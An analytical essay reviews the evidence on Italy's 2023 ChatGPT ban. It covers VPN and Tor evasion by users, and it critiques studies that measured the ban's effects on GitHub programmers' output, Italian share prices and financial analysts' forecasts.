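To see how people behaved, the researchers looked at use of Tor, a free network that hides users' addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of other computers. Most people enter Tor through a publicly listed computer, but some use a bridge, an unlisted entry point that is harder to detect and block. Over the week, the number of people in Italy using bridges was between 9 and 10 per cent higher than predicted (p = 0.039). A gap at least that large would turn up about four times in a hundred if the ban had made no difference.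 Ordinary Tor use was 0.6 per cent higher than predicted (p = 0.856), which is indistinguishable from no change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that users preferred Tor bridges because they are harder for firewalls to identify, which made ChatGPT less likely to block those users. I don't think this explanation can be right, given how Tor works.

A Tor bridge hides where a user's traffic enters the Tor network. Websites receive the traffic from an exit point, and the exit points are publicly listed whether or not the user connects through a bridge. A bridge was therefore no better than ordinary Tor for getting into ChatGPT, except perhaps for people whose employer's network blocked Tor.

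If Italians had taken up Tor to reach ChatGPT, ordinary Tor use should also have risen, because Tor's browser connects through the listed entry points by default. The bridge result could also be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.039 is above the significance threshold of 0.025 that a standard correction for testing two measures sets in place of 0.05. The study's search data are much stronger evidence than its Tor data.

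In their 2024 paper, which replaced the earlier one, Kreitmeir and Raschky moved these estimates to an appendix and called the evidence "tentative". They could not get daily data on actual VPN use. They add that many companies and other organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have evaded the block mainly at home. That matters for their study of programmers' output and for Salvini's complaint that Italians had lost a work tool, because an employee who could reach ChatGPT on a phone in the evening might still have had to do without it at the office.

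The figures for installs, searches and Tor use don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT, or how often they then used it until 28 April. OpenAI was better placed to find out, because it could have looked for accounts opened in Italy that suddenly began connecting from abroad.

### Whether evasion defeated the ban

gHacks concluded that the ban "didn't stop people from reaching OpenAI's services". It certainly didn't stop everyone, but the evidence is far too thin to show that it failed to stop most people. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also described bans of this kind as "often ineffective", on the grounds that a VPN easily gets round them. Whether that made the Italian ban pointless depends on what the Garante wanted from it.

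One purpose of the ban was to protect ChatGPT's users during the inquiry, and evasion partly undermined this. The law firm Withers pointed out that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to collect the contents of users' messages, their device type and their IP address. Of these, a VPN disguises only the IP address, so people who evaded the block still gave OpenAI their conversations. Anyone who had to open a new account, as AtlasVPN suggested some would, also gave it a second set of registration details. Children who used a VPN could still reach ChatGPT without an age check.

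But most of the people the Garante wanted to protect were not evading the block. When it assessed the seriousness of the case in 2024, the Garante mentioned the 1.8 million users but gave more weight to a larger group, potentially the entire Italian population, whose information OpenAI might have collected from the web. Other people's use of VPNs made no difference to this group, because only OpenAI could give them the protection they needed.

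The Garante also aimed to make OpenAI change its practices. Lifting the ban depended on those changes, not on how many Italians were still using ChatGPT.

Evasion does not seem to have undermined this second purpose, though OpenAI would have had little reason to negotiate if all its Italian customers had returned through VPNs. TechRadar reported that OpenAI was refunding Italian subscribers and had stopped renewing subscriptions in the country, so it was giving up income there even if users got round the block. Within a week of the surge in VPN installs, OpenAI also asked the Garante to lift the restriction, which it probably would not have done if VPNs had already solved its problem.

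## What the ban did to developers' output and firms' share prices

Salvini had warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without ChatGPT. Three teams of researchers have tried to measure the effects of the four-week ban, two by counting what programmers produced and one by looking at share prices. Their findings range from a halving of output to an improvement among less experienced programmers.

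All three teams used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same time in an unaffected one:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Suppose Italian programmers went from ten code changes a week to eight, while French programmers went from ten to nine. Both groups may have slowed down for Easter, which fell on 9 April. With this method, the estimated effect of the ban is the Italian decline minus the French one, a loss of one change a week.

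This comparison is valid only if, without the ban, Italy would have followed the same trend as the other countries. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends before the ban. That check can't rule out the effect of something else that happened only in Italy in April 2023.

### The 50 per cent drop

The programming studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every action on a public project. The data don't cover private projects, which include much of the software that companies write for themselves.

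Kreitmeir and Raschky followed 8,193 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France for a 2023 paper, which they finished while the ban was still in force. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by "around 50%" in the first two business days of the ban. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day, 2.4 per cent of users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or half.

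The estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to one of about 2.2, or a relative drop of roughly 10 to 90 per cent. The result covers only people who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 960 of the 1,786 Italians. For a group of that size, a halving means about 23 fewer cases of someone publishing a release over the two days combined.

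Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, or in any measure for users who listed no organisation. The drop in releases was therefore the only significant result out of eight. If the tests were independent and the ban had no effect, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. The drop had also disappeared by the following working days.

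The economists suggested that output fell for those two days because developers were looking for a way round the block. If so, the drop reflects the trouble of setting up a VPN more than the value of ChatGPT.

### A larger sample, and no drop

In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with one on 36,358 users, adding Spain to the comparison countries. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April. Releases became one part of a wider measure of output, which also counts three other things:

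- commits, which are saved changes to code
- closed pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project that someone has accepted or turned down
- closed issues, which are bug reports or requests that someone has dealt with

On an average day, 23 per cent of users produced at least one of these. The ban's estimated effect on that share was a rise of about 3 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 4 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. This rules out a halving of output in this broader sense. The researchers who reported the 50 per cent fall have since superseded that result.

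Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians became less likely to close issues, by about a third from a very low base. They interpret this as a loss on routine work such as debugging. But the result depends on their main analysis allowing Italy and the other countries to diverge at a steady rate over the two weeks. Without that allowance, the fall in closed issues disappears for users as a whole, though not for experienced ones, and overall output shows a significant rise of 5 per cent.

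Surprisingly, less experienced users became about 8 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and their pull requests also did better. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted users as less experienced if they had opened their accounts in 2017 or later. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

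The evidence that beginners' work got better is weaker than it looks. The measure of quality is the share of a user's closed pull requests that the project accepted. This share averages only 2.6 per cent among beginners, which must mean that days without pull requests count as zero. The measure therefore rises when users have more pull requests accepted, even if their pull requests are no better than before. An indicator of whether a user had any pull request accepted that day gives an almost identical result.

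As a check, the economists reran the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier. They found that the Italian beginners' acceptance measure had fallen that week by about half as much as it later rose, so some of the improvement may have been a recovery from that fall.

### Four weeks instead of four days

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found instead that GitHub users in Italy produced 6.4 per cent less during the ban, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 10 per cent. They counted commits, pull requests and new projects by 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Italian users' output returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was back.

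Compared with the last week before the ban, output was down by 8 per cent in the first week of the ban, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. Developers getting around the ban could explain why the effect faded, but not why it returned in the fourth week. That week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy but not in France, where most of the comparison group lived. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but the holiday fell on a Tuesday and they could not adjust for Italians who also took the Monday off.

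Bonabi and colleagues also looked at whether people learned less. Italians took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, a result significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

Their claim that ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing by 9.6 per cent is harder to accept. They measured knowledge sharing by how often people reviewed others' code, reported issues and joined discussions. This activity did not fall significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT, but it rose above its pre-ban level after they got it back, mostly because of one week in mid-May. Italians had the same access to ChatGPT before the ban, so its return does not explain why they then shared more than they had before.

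### Did beginners gain or lose?

Bonabi and colleagues found the largest loss among novices, whose output fell by 15.2 per cent. More experienced users showed no significant change in output. Kreitmeir and Raschky found nearly the reverse, although they studied the same ban on the same website.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
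| Compared with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Matching | None | Similar users, by profile, past activity and languages |
| Output | Whether a user produced anything that day | How much a user produced that week |
| Beginners | Accounts from 2017 or later, about half of users | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Change for beginners | 8% rise | 15% fall |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timescale, arguing that four days is too short to capture software's cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found an 8 per cent fall across all users in the first week, which covers the same four days plus a weekend and Good Friday.

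The choice of countries probably matters less. Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each comparison country in turn. The definition of a beginner does not explain the difference in results either. The 2024 paper defines beginners more broadly. Bonabi and colleagues would call many of them intermediate, but they found no gain among intermediate users either.

The difference in how the teams measured output is a more promising explanation. The main analysis in the 2024 paper still counts someone who drops from twenty commits to ten as active that day, while Bonabi and colleagues record the loss of ten commits. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis with amounts and again found a gain for beginners, but they used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very productive people. They also seem to have included only users who were active on GitHub during the eight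 days, which would exclude anyone who would have been active only in the second week but stayed away because of the ban.

Matching could also contribute, since it gives more weight to French and Portuguese users who resemble the Italians. But the matched groups still differed before the ban, when the Italians were making about 9 per cent more commits.

The study by Bonabi and colleagues is the better guide to overall output, because eight weeks are a sounder baseline than four days. Their result for novices deserves more caution. Novices still produced 8.5 per cent less on average in the four weeks after ChatGPT came back than before the ban. The researchers see this as a lasting disruption to how novices worked, but many new GitHub users are presumably students, and the Italian university calendar could produce the same pattern. Novices' output during the ban was only about 7 per cent lower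 when compared with the weeks after the ban instead of those before it.

### What evasion and other tools do to the estimates

These studies count Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN as having lost access. If 30 per cent of users got round the block, the measured average would be only 70 per cent of the effect of losing access. Including people who had never used ChatGPT reduces the average further. If half of Italian programmers used it, for example, an average loss of 6.4 per cent would mean a loss of about 13 per cent for each user.

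Evasion biases estimates of how much ChatGPT helped programmers, so they should correct for it. Estimates of how much the Garante's order harmed Italy should include the effect of evasion, which is one of the reasons the harm was limited. Time spent setting up a VPN is also part of that harm, but counting it in an estimate of ChatGPT's value makes ChatGPT look more useful than it was.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out evasion by looking at the first week alone, when they thought few people would have a VPN. They report similar results, but this is weak evidence against evasion because VPN installs and searches peaked in the first three days of April.

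They also tested whether programmers switched to GitHub Copilot. Output fell by 5 per cent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in other projects. The difference is consistent with Copilot having reduced the ban's effect, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

Italians could still reach Claude, and OpenAI's own models, through Poe, so the researchers were too quick to rule out other chatbots as substitutes. They argue that nobody could have switched to Bard or Claude because Google and Anthropic had not yet launched them in Europe.

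All these figures come from spring 2023, when Copilot could only complete pieces of code and programmers copied ChatGPT's answers into their work by hand. Coding agents now write, run and test whole programs, so a similar block would probably disrupt developers' work much more today.

### The 9 per cent fall in share prices

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the largest claim about business. It reported that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 per cent during the ban. The main test counted companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as exposed, because ChatGPT could help with many of their employees' tasks. The researchers left out finance. They then paired 228 listed Italian companies with 228 in the rest of the EU and Britain, matched by industry,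 size and profitability.

The table below uses the paper's simplest regression to show each group's return, in percentage points, relative to less exposed companies outside Italy. The 9 per cent figure does not mean that exposed Italian companies lost 9 per cent of their value or fell 9 per cent behind other Italian companies.

| | Less exposed | More exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | 0 | +4.7 | +4.7 |
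| Italy | +2.7 | −1.3 | −4.0 |
| Italy minus other countries | +2.7 | −6.0 | −8.7 |

Within Italy, exposed companies did about 4 points worse than other companies. The rest of the 8.7-point estimate comes from other countries, where exposed companies did better than others. Including this difference is legitimate, since exposed Italian companies might have made the same gains without the ban, but it makes the result depend heavily on the comparison group. The confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 16 points.

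A 9 per cent fall in share price is far too large for one month without ChatGPT to explain. A share price reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make. If a company is worth fifteen times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6 per cent. A 9 per cent fall would equal the loss of about sixteen months' profit, and even the 4-point gap within Italy would equal about seven.

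Investors may have feared that the ban would last much longer or that similar bans would follow. Bertomeu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, noting that exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But they also write that people widely expected it to return, which makes such a large loss of confidence harder to explain.

Unrelated news could also explain the result. The information sector includes telephone companies, and the researchers gave larger companies more weight, so events at one big operator could move the result considerably. To test whether exposed companies react more to bad news about Italy, the researchers looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. They found no significant gap between exposed and less exposed industries. But the same test showed small Italian companies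 outperforming by 9.6 points in three days, so gaps of this size can appear for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues state that their results concern the potential long-term cost of restricting AI and do not measure the ban's actual damage or its effect on welfare. Jeremy Bertomeu was less guarded in public, saying that the data "demonstrate what can go wrong" when regulators skip cost-benefit analysis and public input (Savat 2023, *A cautionary tale*). The study itself puts no value on privacy, so it is not a cost-benefit analysis.

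### Fewer forecasts from Italian analysts

In August 2025, the same four researchers published a journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract focuses on financial analysts, who study companies and forecast their earnings, and does not mention the 9 per cent figure.

The working paper had already compared analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. This is a stronger design than the one for share prices, because news about a company reaches both groups. The sample was only 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy. In April, the month of the ban, the chance that a company received at least one forecast from the Italian group fell by 11 percentage points relative to the foreign group. But the researchers compared April only with January to March, so if Italian analysts usually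 issue fewer forecasts in April, that would look like an effect of the ban.

The 2025 article adds evidence that the analysts had been using AI. Bertomeu and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on analysts' reports and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. The negative effects were greater among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated, a pattern that a seasonal lull would not obviously explain. Forecasts also became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information.

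The researchers also found that the bid–ask spread, the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers want, widened on Italian shares. It tends to grow when traders worry that others know more than they do. In the working paper, the increase was about 2.8 per cent of the share price, compared with an average spread of 1.6 per cent in the sample. It is hard to believe that losing ChatGPT for a month more than doubled this cost of trading, especially as foreign investors could still use it. The analysts' forecasts are much better evidence that the ban affected people's work.
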